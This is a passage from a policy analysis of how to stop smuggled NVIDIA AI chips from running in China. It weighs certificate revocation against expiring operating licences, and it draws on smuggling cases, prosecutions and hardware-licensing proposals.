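If the holder of the 64 missing GPUs keeps them for its own work instead of renting them out, they form a closed cluster. This is a group of chips that its owner runs for itself, with no outside party checking their identity. A closed cluster can have an ordinary internet connection. A hospital's cluster with no internet connection isn't closed if another company's key-release service checks its GPUs before unlocking a model.

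### The argument and its premises

The argument that revocation is useless here has three premises:

1. The owner is the only relying party.
2. The owner wants the chips to work.
3. The chips can compute without proving their identity to anyone outside.

If all of these premises are true, no one who would refuse a revoked chip is ever in a position to do so. The owner could find its chips' serial numbers on the revocation list and keep using the chips. The argument is valid, so its importance depends on how many clusters meet the premises.

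The third premise is true of today's GPUs, and would fail only if the chips needed an operating licence.

We can also usually assume that the owner wants the chips to work. An exception would be a university that bought servers in good faith, learned from a revocation that they had been smuggled, and sent them back. But trading in these GPUs is legal inside China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), so a Chinese owner who discovers the smuggling has little legal reason to give them up.

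The weakest premise is that the owner is the only relying party. Almost every cluster needs something from other companies, and any of them could in principle check whether the chips' identities have been revoked before supplying it.

### Repairs, parts, software and models

NVIDIA has argued that building data centres from smuggled parts is "a losing proposition" because data centres "require service and support", which it gives only to authorised products (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

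However, by July 2025 about a dozen small, independent Chinese companies were repairing restricted NVIDIA chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 a month and could test them in a room with space for 256 servers. It charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. People in the industry told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. At that rate, the 64 GPUs would need about 13 to 32 repairs a year, costing $18,000 to $90,000 in total. That is less than 4% of the $2.5 million the eight servers cost in the earlier example.

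Repair shops might not be able to keep up with all the smuggled chips that need repair. A dozen shops each handling 500 chips a month could repair 72,000 a year, but Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips implies at least 93,000 repairs a year once the chips have aged. NVIDIA's argument therefore has some merit at a national scale, although the repair trade was growing quickly in 2025.

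A shortage of repairs would affect diverted chips whether or not NVIDIA had revoked them. Repair shops already know the chips are diverted, and NVIDIA refuses to support diverted systems anyway, according to its spokesperson in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Revocation might help if a holder sent a broken GPU to NVIDIA through a partner in Malaysia and claimed on the warranty, which normally lasts three years. NVIDIA could then read the chip's certificate and refuse to replace it, but it could also check a private list of missing chips without revoking the chip.

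Spare parts are an even weaker point of control, because a new fan or memory chip works regardless of the GPU's certificate. Withholding driver updates would degrade the cluster only slowly.

Encrypted models are an exception, but the cluster's owner can use open ones instead. CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick found in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a Chinese military laboratory requested 16 H100s in May 2025 to work with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Anyone can download both models.

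That leaves paying customers and resale. An owner who wants either has to deal with people who might check the chips' identities, and the cluster is then no longer fully closed. How much this matters depends on who has the diverted chips and what they do with them.

### Universities and the military

The best records come from public institutions, because they publish many of their purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published a study of restricted NVIDIA chips on 9 September 2026. It used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes into China:

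- Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Companies with opaque ownership imported chips into Southeast Asia. The study's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

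The Megaspeed figure covers all Megaspeed's imports, so it doesn't measure diversion. C4ADS acknowledges that the other two figures are almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the available documents mention explicitly.

The university purchases were small and often part of much larger orders. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a state-owned communications institute that awarded a contract for four A100s to run a management platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. Buyers like these would probably run the chips on their own premises for years without anyone checking the chips' identities.

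Much the same is true of most military buyers. WireScreen, a company that maps Chinese business networks, examined over 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies involved (Costello (2026), *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*). Tom's Hardware reports that military units tried about 500 times to get NVIDIA hardware. The records go back to 2019, before the controls began, and a request doesn't prove delivery. The evidence is better for some purchases, such as a server with eight A100s that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought in July 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*).

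Most of the military requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips to install on site, but several were for cloud computing. In July 2024 one unit sought 10 million core-hours from a supplier able to provide V100 or A100 GPUs. Costello also found that military buyers increasingly used companies that rent out computing power. A customer renting a chip could check its certificate, but a military unit looking for restricted GPUs would probably accept one even if its certificate were on hold.

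### AI companies and data centres

AI companies probably use far more diverted chips than universities do, but the evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a model. The chips were reportedly first installed in data centres in countries where NVIDIA could sell them. After server companies inspected the equipment there, it was reportedly dismantled and shipped to China. A revocation check during the inspection would have found nothing wrong, because the chips hadn't been diverted yet.

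A company that trains its own models on its own chips has a closed cluster, even if it has millions of customers. Those customers pay for the model's answers and normally don't see a certificate for the GPU that produced them. They could check the GPU's certificate only if the company offered attestation, and a company with smuggled chips has a strong reason not to offer it.

Data centres that rent out GPUs are more exposed to revocation because their customers could demand attestation. But a Chinese AI company that can't lawfully buy a B200 may be willing to rent one without asking where it came from. The Financial Times found that Chinese distributors began selling smuggled B200s to data centres serving Chinese AI groups in May 2025, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Quartz also reported plans to install more than 115,000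 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in western China.

The buyer can also be an ordinary business. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), describes a company in eastern China that ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a data centre there, in case NVIDIA's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the GPUs went to China. The buyer made electrical appliances, according to a press account that Epoch AI quotes. If the company wanted the GPUs for its own products, it would no more need a checkpoint than a university would.

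### What the prosecutions show

The US Justice Department has charged people in several smuggling schemes. The largest involves servers made by Supermicro, which prosecutors have not charged. According to the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The conspirators allegedly sent at least $510 million worth to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

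On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleged that the group had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

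In a separate case, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). The table adds two cases that Gerut describes. Apart from the Hao Global guilty pleas, most of the information in the table is alleged.

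| Case | Period | Chips | Alleged or known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 2024–2025 | About 80,000, by Epoch AI's estimate | Customers in China, some with military ties |
| Hao Global | October 2024 – May 2025 | 1,776 believed to have reached China | Unnamed buyers in China and elsewhere |
| Tampa front company | October 2024 – January 2025 | 400 A100s shipped; two later attempts failed | Unnamed buyers in China |
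| Kelly, English and Zheng | From May 2023 | None in two failed orders, for 750 and 500 servers | Unnamed buyers in China |

Epoch AI also lists a case involving a company called ALX Solutions and about 1,600 H100s. The Supermicro scheme would be about 20 times the size of the Hao Global, Tampa and ALX cases combined, so the fate of its servers matters most. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of several end customers. Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned NVIDIA chips in its data centres.

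The cases reveal much more about brokers than about users. The published accounts of the December charges don't make clear whether Megaspeed's customers received the servers or rented time on them. A customer with its own servers could avoid checkpoints altogether, while a rental business would have to find customers who didn't check.

Many chips pass through a market before reaching the user. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online platforms. Among listings that gave a stock figure, the average was about 1,200 GPUs for whole servers and 400 for single cards. Some listings were probably fake. In each genuine sale, the buyer could check whether the chips had been revoked, but people shopping for restricted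 chips already expect them to be smuggled.

### How much the holder would lose

A simple model gives a sense of the cost to different holders once their chips' certificates have been revoked:

loss = *s* × *c* × *r*

Here *s* is the share of the chip's value that depends on parties who check certificates, *c* is the chance that those parties have the current status, and *r* is the chance that they refuse a revoked chip. For a mostly private cluster, *s* might be 0.2, to allow for resale and an occasional outside customer. If *c* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5, the holder loses 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9% of the chip's value. For a rental business, *s* might be 0.8, so with the same *c* and *r* it would lose 36%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

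| Holder | *s* | *c* | *r* | Loss | Loss on $2.5 million of servers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully closed cluster | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0% | $0 |
| Mostly private cluster | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% | $225,000 |
| Rental business | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% | $900,000 |
| Rental business with tolerant customers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.6% | $90,000 |

The last row is my guess at a data centre in China whose customers know that its chips are restricted.

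 Such a business would lose less than a mostly private cluster, although far more of its income comes from outsiders.

Better data would make little difference to these results. The mostly private cluster's loss would rise only from 9% to 10% if every checking party had the chips' current status, but it would reach 18% if every checking party refused revoked chips.

A 9% loss is close to what a second Shenzhen shop charges for one repair, about 10% of a GPU's original price. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and a buyer willing to pay 50% more probably wouldn't be put off by a 9% loss. But the reports that Grunewald and Fist reviewed suggest that smuggled chips cost little more than lawful ones in the United States. If so, a rental business might find it hard to absorb a 36% loss.

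Revocation is weaker still as a deterrent, because a buyer deciding whether to buy smuggled chips doesn't know whether the maker will revoke them. If the chance of revocation is one in four, in line with Epoch AI's middle guess for detection, the expected loss falls to about 2% for the mostly private cluster and 9% for the rental business.

The model probably overstates the chip's loss of value in one respect, because a holder whose customers refuse the chip can still use it for its own work.

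### What revocation could still do

Even when revocation doesn't stop a cluster from running, it could lower resale prices, warn innocent buyers, mark chips for seizure and support prosecutions. A list of stolen or missing serial numbers could do some of this just as well, without revoking any certificates.

Revocation would affect resale prices most if the owner tried to sell old GPUs outside China, where more buyers would worry about the law. A serial-number list would work less well, because sellers can change labels. In the investigation that led to Hao Global, workers allegedly replaced NVIDIA's labels on GPUs with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN".

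An innocent buyer who can switch the GPU on before paying is also better off with a certificate check. A buyer who sees only photographs can't run one, so a public list of serial numbers would be more practical for them, though a number's absence from the list would prove very little.

For seizures, a serial-number list is a good first screen. The GPUs in a crate at a port are switched off, and customs officers can read a label much faster than they can set up a test. If they suspected someone had changed the label, they would need the chip's certificate. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers before an inspection.

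However, neither method requires revocation. Investigators can read a seized chip's certificate and compare it with a private list of missing chips, which avoids warning the smugglers. Investigators are also unlikely to reach a closed cluster in China. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit what BIS can investigate there.

Prosecutors could use a chip's identity to trace it back through the companies that sold it, if those companies kept records. A serial number would work as well if the label was genuine. Revocation would add a dated public notice, which could make it harder for someone who later bought or serviced the chip to claim ignorance. This could matter because US export law reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations. A dated public list of serial numbers would give much the same notice. In the cases so far,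 prosecutors have relied heavily on other evidence, including private messages, false shipping papers and the surveillance footage of the hair dryer.

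## Licences that expire: making the chip itself the enforcer

Revocation can't stop a closed cluster, because today's GPUs can compute without proving anything to an outside party. A chip that needed a signed operating licence would stop or slow down once the licence expired. The chip would check the licence itself, so enforcement wouldn't depend on landlords, customers or repair shops checking the chip's certificate.

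### What happens when no message arrives

Under revocation, relying parties trust a chip until its maker tells them not to, which engineers call default-allow. An operating licence is default-deny, so the chip works only while it holds a current permission and stops if no renewal arrives.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that expiring licences are the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but blocking a new licence would only cause the chip to stop working when the old one expired.

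| | Revocation | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| No message arrives | Relying parties still trust the chip | The chip stops when its licence runs out |
| Acting against a diverted chip | The maker lists it and a relying party refuses it | The signer declines to renew |
| Effect on a closed cluster | None | It stops |
| The server fails | Lawful chips keep computing | Lawful chips stop if the failure outlasts their licences |
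| Chips already sold | The maker can revoke their certificates now | They need new firmware, and their owners have to install it |

Default-deny doesn't remove the need to detect diversion. A licence is a small file that can be emailed, so the Malaysian firm in the running example could keep applying for licences and forwarding them to Shenzhen. The signer would keep renewing them until it had reason to suspect diversion. But someone would have to keep making false applications for as long as the chips ran, and the signer could demand an inspection or a location check before each renewal. The signer is in effect a relying party that every chip has to come back to, so it could refuse to renew the licence of any chip whose certificate the maker had put on hold.

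### Offline licensing through firmware

The simplest design needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) developed it from ideas in reports by CNAS and by RAND, an American research organisation. A regulator signs a small file that identifies one chip, carries a licence number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. The sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

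The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the maker's signature on the firmware keeps anyone from swapping in a different key. When the chip starts, it does the following:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has used before, grants a sensible allowance and has a valid signature.
3. It records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
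4. It computes normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

If the chip finds no valid licence, it sends an error message and refuses to compute. Ansari describes a gentler version from RAND, in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features by licence.

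The design requires a chip that rejects firmware its maker hasn't signed, rejects older firmware after an update, and keeps a record its owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's product brief implies that the H100 has all three features, but doesn't specify how much room is left for the record. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, each of which it can write once. If every licence used one bit, 60 bits would cover five years of monthly licences. However, a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers down, so every restart would use another bit. The chip could instead send the regulator a random number at each start and wait for a signed reply. This needs no record, but it makes every restart depend on the regulator.

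In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. The firmware is probably simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limit was, because it doesn't have to identify what the chip is computing. Two years later, Ansari still described this kind of remote disablement as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

Unlike new hardware, a firmware update could in principle add licensing to chips that are already in use. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Owners could then prove through attestation that their chips no longer accept the old version. These incentives might work well on a cloud company that wants more GPUs. They wouldn't sway the holder of the 64 missing GPUs, who can keep the old firmware just as they could avoid a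 revocation check by not installing a new driver. Firmware licensing would therefore do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled. It would mainly affect chips that lawful owners had updated before someone diverted the chips.

### Thousands of small switches

Firmware gives each chip one lock, which someone with laboratory equipment might be able to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of locks instead. Designers would spread small circuits called security blocks across the chip, each performing a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block without permission would stop performing its operation, and the chip's calculations would go wrong.

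Each block generates a random number to renew its permission. The chip's owner collects these numbers and sends them to an authoriser, who signs a licence for each. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, then adds to a stored allowance, which falls with every operation.

Each licence is valid for only one random number, so an old licence can't be reused. Suppose a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and every block got two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would have signed about 36 trillion numbers, and the chance that a new 128-bit number matched any of them would be about 1 in 10^25. The blocks in the main design also hold no secrets, so taking a chip apart would not help a thief forge a licence.

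A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, but the security blocks are meant to force anyone unlocking a chip to get past thousands of separate circuits. They would have to do this without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them, and then start again on the next chip. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough wouldn't defeat them all.

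The design's main goal is to stop a secret, privately run project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a state that has the chips in its own laboratories is harder, and Petrie treats it as a more ambitious target. The holder of 64 GPUs poses a much smaller threat. The eight servers cost $2.5 million, or about $39,000 per GPU, so an unlocking method that cost $50,000 per chip would make no commercial sense.

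These blocks can't be added to a finished chip, so makers would have to build them into a new generation, and older chips would remain in use for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that much of the world's computing power would be outside any such scheme during the transition, but predicts that this share would shrink as new chips replace old ones. A design flaw in the blocks could also stop lawful chips from working, and nobody can patch wiring after manufacture. Petrie answers that chipmakers already manage this risk for the many other ready-made circuits they use.

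Renewal could be awkward for air-gapped sites too. Each chip would have to send out about 10 kB of random-looking numbers, and a cautious operator might worry that those numbers could conceal secrets.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The third design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts the checks in a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it. A tamper-detecting enclosure surrounds both. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), included a protected clock and a mechanism to disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

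Besides enforcing an operating licence, FlexHEG could, for example, limit the size of a training run or prove to another country how much computing power went into a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version in which the signed licence also states the oldest firmware that the guarantee processor may run. The processor stores its rules and a private key, and it blocks the AI chip if the licence has run out or the firmware is too old. The signer could therefore force owners to install updates, which NVIDIA can't do with its drivers today.

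The processor needs a trustworthy way to measure time. A secure clock would make a 30-day licence end after 30 calendar days. A cycle counter measures use instead, so an operator could save up licensed use by leaving chips idle. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to detect this.

When a licence expires, the processor could block the chip completely or fall back to a "baseline ruleset", which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Under these rules, the chip might still work in a small cluster, or run programs that the authorities had already approved. A hospital in a licensing dispute could keep using its diagnostic model. But if the rules allowed any cluster too small to train the most powerful models, the 64 missing GPUs would probably keep working too. A flaw in the baseline would also be hard to fix, because owners who benefited from it could decline the update.

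FlexHEG would take the most work to build. An existing prototype measures a chip's power use, only one of the inputs a guarantee processor might need. Petrie and Aarne think a version that could easily be added to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card, could be ready in two to four years. Building it into the accelerators would take longer. They estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. The enclosure also has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip without giving an intruder a way in.

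Nobody has shown that such an enclosure would hold against a state. The best comparable products protect small cryptographic processors. No one has publicly broken the current ones, but Petrie and Aarne think states probably could. They don't know how much work each device would take. If a skilled team needed a month per chip, the attack would hardly help a country that wants 100,000 of them. It would defeat the whole scheme if a technician could repeat it in an hour.

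Proponents reply that the hardware doesn't have to be perfect if inspectors can see signs of tampering. Ansari favours this standard and compares it to international nuclear inspections. It suits lawful data centres that have agreed to inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise includes offline licensing in a system where every chip sits in a monitored facility and licences reduce the inspectors' work. But American inspectors will not examine seals in a closed cluster in Shenzhen, so the enclosure there has to disable the chip by itself, which is harder to engineer.

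### The 64 GPUs on a 30-day licence

Suppose the 64 GPUs had been designed to require licences. Each licence lasts 30 calendar days, and operators apply for a new one every 10 days so that they always have time to spare. On day 10 of the current licence, the holder applies and the signer refuses, because an inspector has reported the servers missing. The GPUs keep working for another 20 days and stop on day 30.

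The holder therefore still gets 1,280 GPU-days of computing after the refusal. In the earlier timeline, the maker decided 70 days after the diversion, so the GPUs would stop on day 90. With revocation alone, a closed cluster could have done about 70,000 GPU-days of work over the next three years.

A lawful operator with the same licences, such as a hospital or a research group, could have its renewal server fail on day 10. It would then receive no new licence, just as if the signer had refused to issue one. Its GPUs would stop on day 30, the same day as the smuggler's, unless engineers repaired the server by day 29.

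Changing the length of the licence helps one party at the other's expense:

| Licence length | Time left when operators renew | Longest outage that is always harmless | How long a refused chip can still run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5–7 days |
| 30 days | 20 days | 20 days | 20–30 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60–90 days |

Each extra day on a licence gives more protection against an outage, but it also gives a smuggler another day of computing. Because a diverted cluster could otherwise run for years, the 30-day or even the 90-day licence seems a better compromise than the 7-day one. Short licences would make more sense in an emergency where a regulator wanted to stop chips within days, such as after the discovery that a model had become dangerous.

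Operators who wait until the last moment to renew get much less protection from outages. If a company with 10,000 GPUs renewed each licence on its final day, and the expiry dates were spread evenly over the month, a three-day outage would stop about 1,000 of them. Storing spare licences would help, but a smuggler could store them too. Petrie's 2024 design addresses this by having the regulator require proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

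A power cut could upset these calculations, because in the security-block design a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, and the chip then needs new licences for new random numbers. If a lawful data centre lost power while the licensing server was down, its GPUs would stay off until the server came back, even if their licences had 20 days left. Petrie recommends backup channels for renewals, such as satellite links or a courier with a storage device. A diverted cluster that had been refused new licences would also lose its remaining allowance in a power cut, so its holder would have a strong incentive to avoid one.

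### A stolen key, a lost key and joint signing

A broken server delays renewals, but losing control of the signing key would be much worse. A thief with the key could license every diverted chip that accepts its signatures. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, no one could issue new licences, and the chips that depend on it would all stop working as their licences expired. Keeping more copies reduces the risk of losing the key but increases the risk of theft.

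Theft of the private key would be hard to undo. With firmware licensing, the maker could release an update containing a new public key, but smugglers would keep the old firmware and use the stolen key. In the security-block design, the public key is part of the wiring, so the maker couldn't change it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all.

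The other main safeguard is joint signing, in which a chip accepts a licence only if enough separate parties have signed it. For example, suppose there are three signers, each with a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. Each is also unavailable 1% of the time, and these failures are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Share of time when nobody can issue one |
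|---|---:|---:|
| One signer only, no others | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two of three signers makes both dangers about 30 times smaller than with a single signer. Requiring all three gives the best protection against theft, but any one signer could then stop every renewal, by accident or on purpose. The percentages are illustrative, and it is optimistic to assume that the signers fail independently, because one flaw could expose every key if all three used the same signing software.

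Joint signing could also reassure foreign buyers, because the signers could be different governments. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need a majority of governments, all of them, or one from an agreed group. These rules divide power very differently. If any one government can issue a licence, a buyer whom the US government refuses can turn to another, and so can a smuggler. Ansari rates multiparty approval of training runs, a closely related idea, as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled what should happen when a signer doesn't respond.

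### Would anyone buy a licensed chip?

Most customers would presumably prefer a chip that nobody else can switch off. NVIDIA has rejected kill switches partly for this reason. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because many states won't accept someone else having such power over their computers. Buyers might turn to makers that don't require licences. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that countries able to make their own chips could leave an international scheme by producing chips without the guarantee hardware.

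Proponents answer that licensing could gain sales as well as lose them. If governments relaxed export controls for chips with expiring licences, some customers would be choosing between a licensed chip and no advanced American chip. This argument seems to hold for countries under tight restrictions, as long as other suppliers are well behind. It is much weaker for a customer in Europe or Japan who can already buy the same chip without a licence and would take on the risk of an outage or a political dispute for nothing in return.

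Petrie and colleagues also propose making the guarantee processor open source, so that buyers could check it for hidden controls. They would use the baseline ruleset to limit what a signer could take away. Both measures would increase trust, though a country that feared being cut off in a crisis might still want its own chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to spread widely enough. By then, other suppliers may hold more of the market, so a rule that bound only today's few leading companies would cover less of it. US law may not make firms develop the mechanisms sooner. The passages of the pending Chip Security Act that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* call for ways to verify whether a chip has been diverted, and periodic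 audits would satisfy them.

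## Who may order a revocation

In the running example, the maker put the 64 missing GPUs on hold without asking anyone. It used three powers that could belong to different bodies. The first is to find that the chips were diverted, which is a question of fact about where the servers went and whether the export rules allowed it. The second is to decide whether to revoke, which requires judgement, since a government that knows about a diversion might prefer to watch the chips for a while and catch more of the smugglers. The third is to sign the revocation, which requires the CA's private key.

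An inspector, a company's own investigators or a court could find that a chip was diverted, but today only the chip's maker can sign the revocation. In NVIDIA's sample status response, the signature comes from an "NVIDIA OCSP Responder" whose own certificate NVIDIA issued. BIS could publish a list of diverted chips, and a hospital could consult it, but NVIDIA's verifiers check for NVIDIA's signature, so the list would not affect their results.

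### What the makers' published rules allow

A CA's certificate policy normally states when the CA will revoke a certificate. Intel's *EK Certificate Policy* (2014) covers keys in the security modules of ordinary computers, not AI accelerators, but it shows how one chipmaker has written such rules. It requires Intel to revoke a certificate when the link between a device and its public key is no longer valid. This can happen when someone may have compromised the private key, or when the certificate's subscriber or another authorised party has asked for revocation.

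Diversion is not among the examples and doesn't fit the general rule, because a smuggled device still matches its key. But the policy also says, without listing grounds, that a CA "may summarily revoke certificates within its domain". The policy would therefore probably allow Intel to revoke a diverted device's certificate, but would not require it to.

Two other rules would make the policy harder to apply to diverted chips. The policy forbids suspension, so Intel couldn't place a certificate on hold while it investigated. It also forbids certificates from including anything that uniquely identifies the device, so Intel would need separate records to work out which certificates belonged to a missing shipment.

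Intel (2020) specifies the format of the certificates and revocation lists it issues for its server processors, but not the grounds for revocation. Intel has used revocation against misuse. After academics published an attack called TEE.fail, they ran a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists so that the bot's attestations would fail, and asked everyone running a verifier to fetch the new list. A sample checking tool supplied with the bot used an old saved list and kept accepting the fakes. Intel described the revocation as a response to the attack and mentioned no outside order.

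AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes certificates for AMD's server processors. AMD publishes a revocation list for each product line, but the specification gives no grounds for adding an entry. AMD generates a chip's certificate whenever someone requests it, and every such certificate has the serial number zero. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by issuer and serial number, so it seems AMD couldn't list one chip without listing every other chip with the same issuer.

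AMD could instead refuse to generate new certificates for a diverted processor. But each certificate lasts seven years, and AMD lets customers download certificates in advance for firmware it hasn't released yet. A smuggler who had saved a few could probably go without new ones for most of the processor's useful life.

NVIDIA's attestation documents don't make clear whether diversion would be grounds for revoking a GPU's certificate. NVIDIA's device identity site (2023) offers one way to report a problem, under the heading "Report Compromise", which suits a stolen key much better than a missing server.

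### The maker, under contract

The simplest arrangement is for the maker to keep all three powers and write the rules into its terms of sale. A clause could, for example, let the maker place a chip on hold if the buyer moves it without permission or refuses an inspection. The maker already has the signing key and the best records of which chips it made, so it can act faster than anyone else.

A chip maker doesn't strictly need a contract to revoke a certificate, because the certificate is the maker's own statement, which it can withdraw. A contract clause allowing revocation matters mainly if the buyer sues over lost business or a lower resale price. Distributors and resellers would each have to pass the clause on to the next buyer. A smuggler holding the chips in Shenzhen won't have signed it, but seems unlikely to sue in an American court.

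The main objection to letting the maker order revocations is that it has the wrong incentives. Revoking a large customer's chips costs the maker future sales and means admitting that its screening failed. Megaspeed is a discouraging example, since NVIDIA's chief executive said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, even though NVIDIA had reportedly stopped selling to it. A maker could also abuse the power by threatening to revoke the chips of customers who paid late or planned to buy from a rival.

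### What BIS can already order

BIS has investigators, access to export records and legal authority over US-made chips after they leave the country, so it is the natural body to determine whether a chip was diverted. But its familiar powers are mostly prohibitions, and a revocation order would require the chip's maker to act.

| Power | What it does | Would it make NVIDIA revoke the 64 certificates? |
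|---|---|---|
| Denial order | Bars a named person from US exports, and bars others from supplying that person or servicing their US-exported items | No, but NVIDIA would have to stop serving the firm |
| Temporary denial order | Does the same at short notice to prevent an imminent violation, usually for up to 180 days at a time | No, for the same reason |
| Entity List | Requires a licence to send specified items to a named party | No, because it governs shipments and transfers |
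| "Is informed" letter | Tells a company that particular exports need a licence | No, because it also governs exports |

BIS can use these powers quickly. In August 2022 it told NVIDIA by letter that the company needed a licence to send A100s and H100s to China, weeks before publishing general rules. A similar letter about the Malaysian firm could stop NVIDIA from sending it more chips, but wouldn't change the status of the 64 the firm already has.

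BIS has also made findings about individual items. In March 2022 it published a list, by tail number, of about 100 aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of the export rules, and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired one might be breaking the law. BIS could do the same for GPUs, using serial numbers or certificate numbers. The list did not require Boeing to withdraw any document about the planes, so it is a precedent for identifying diverted chips but not for ordering a chipmaker to sign a revocation.

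A ban on servicing diverted items might still get BIS most of what it wants. If a verifier queries the status of a missing GPU and NVIDIA's server returns "good", BIS could argue that NVIDIA is servicing an item it knows to be diverted. NVIDIA could comply by returning "unknown", without making any claim about the chip. Because NVIDIA's remote verifier treats "unknown" as an error, the GPU would fail attestation just as if NVIDIA had revoked it. This reading of "servicing" is untested, and NVIDIA could reply that it is serving the hospital that sent the query, not the smuggler.

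Licence conditions are a firmer route. BIS can attach conditions when it approves an export, so it could require the exporter to place chips on hold within, say, five days of a BIS finding. Under the new licensing rule for Southeast Asia, a sale like the one in the example might now need a licence. But a condition would apply only to exports that BIS approves from then on, and hundreds of thousands of diverted chips were exported without one.

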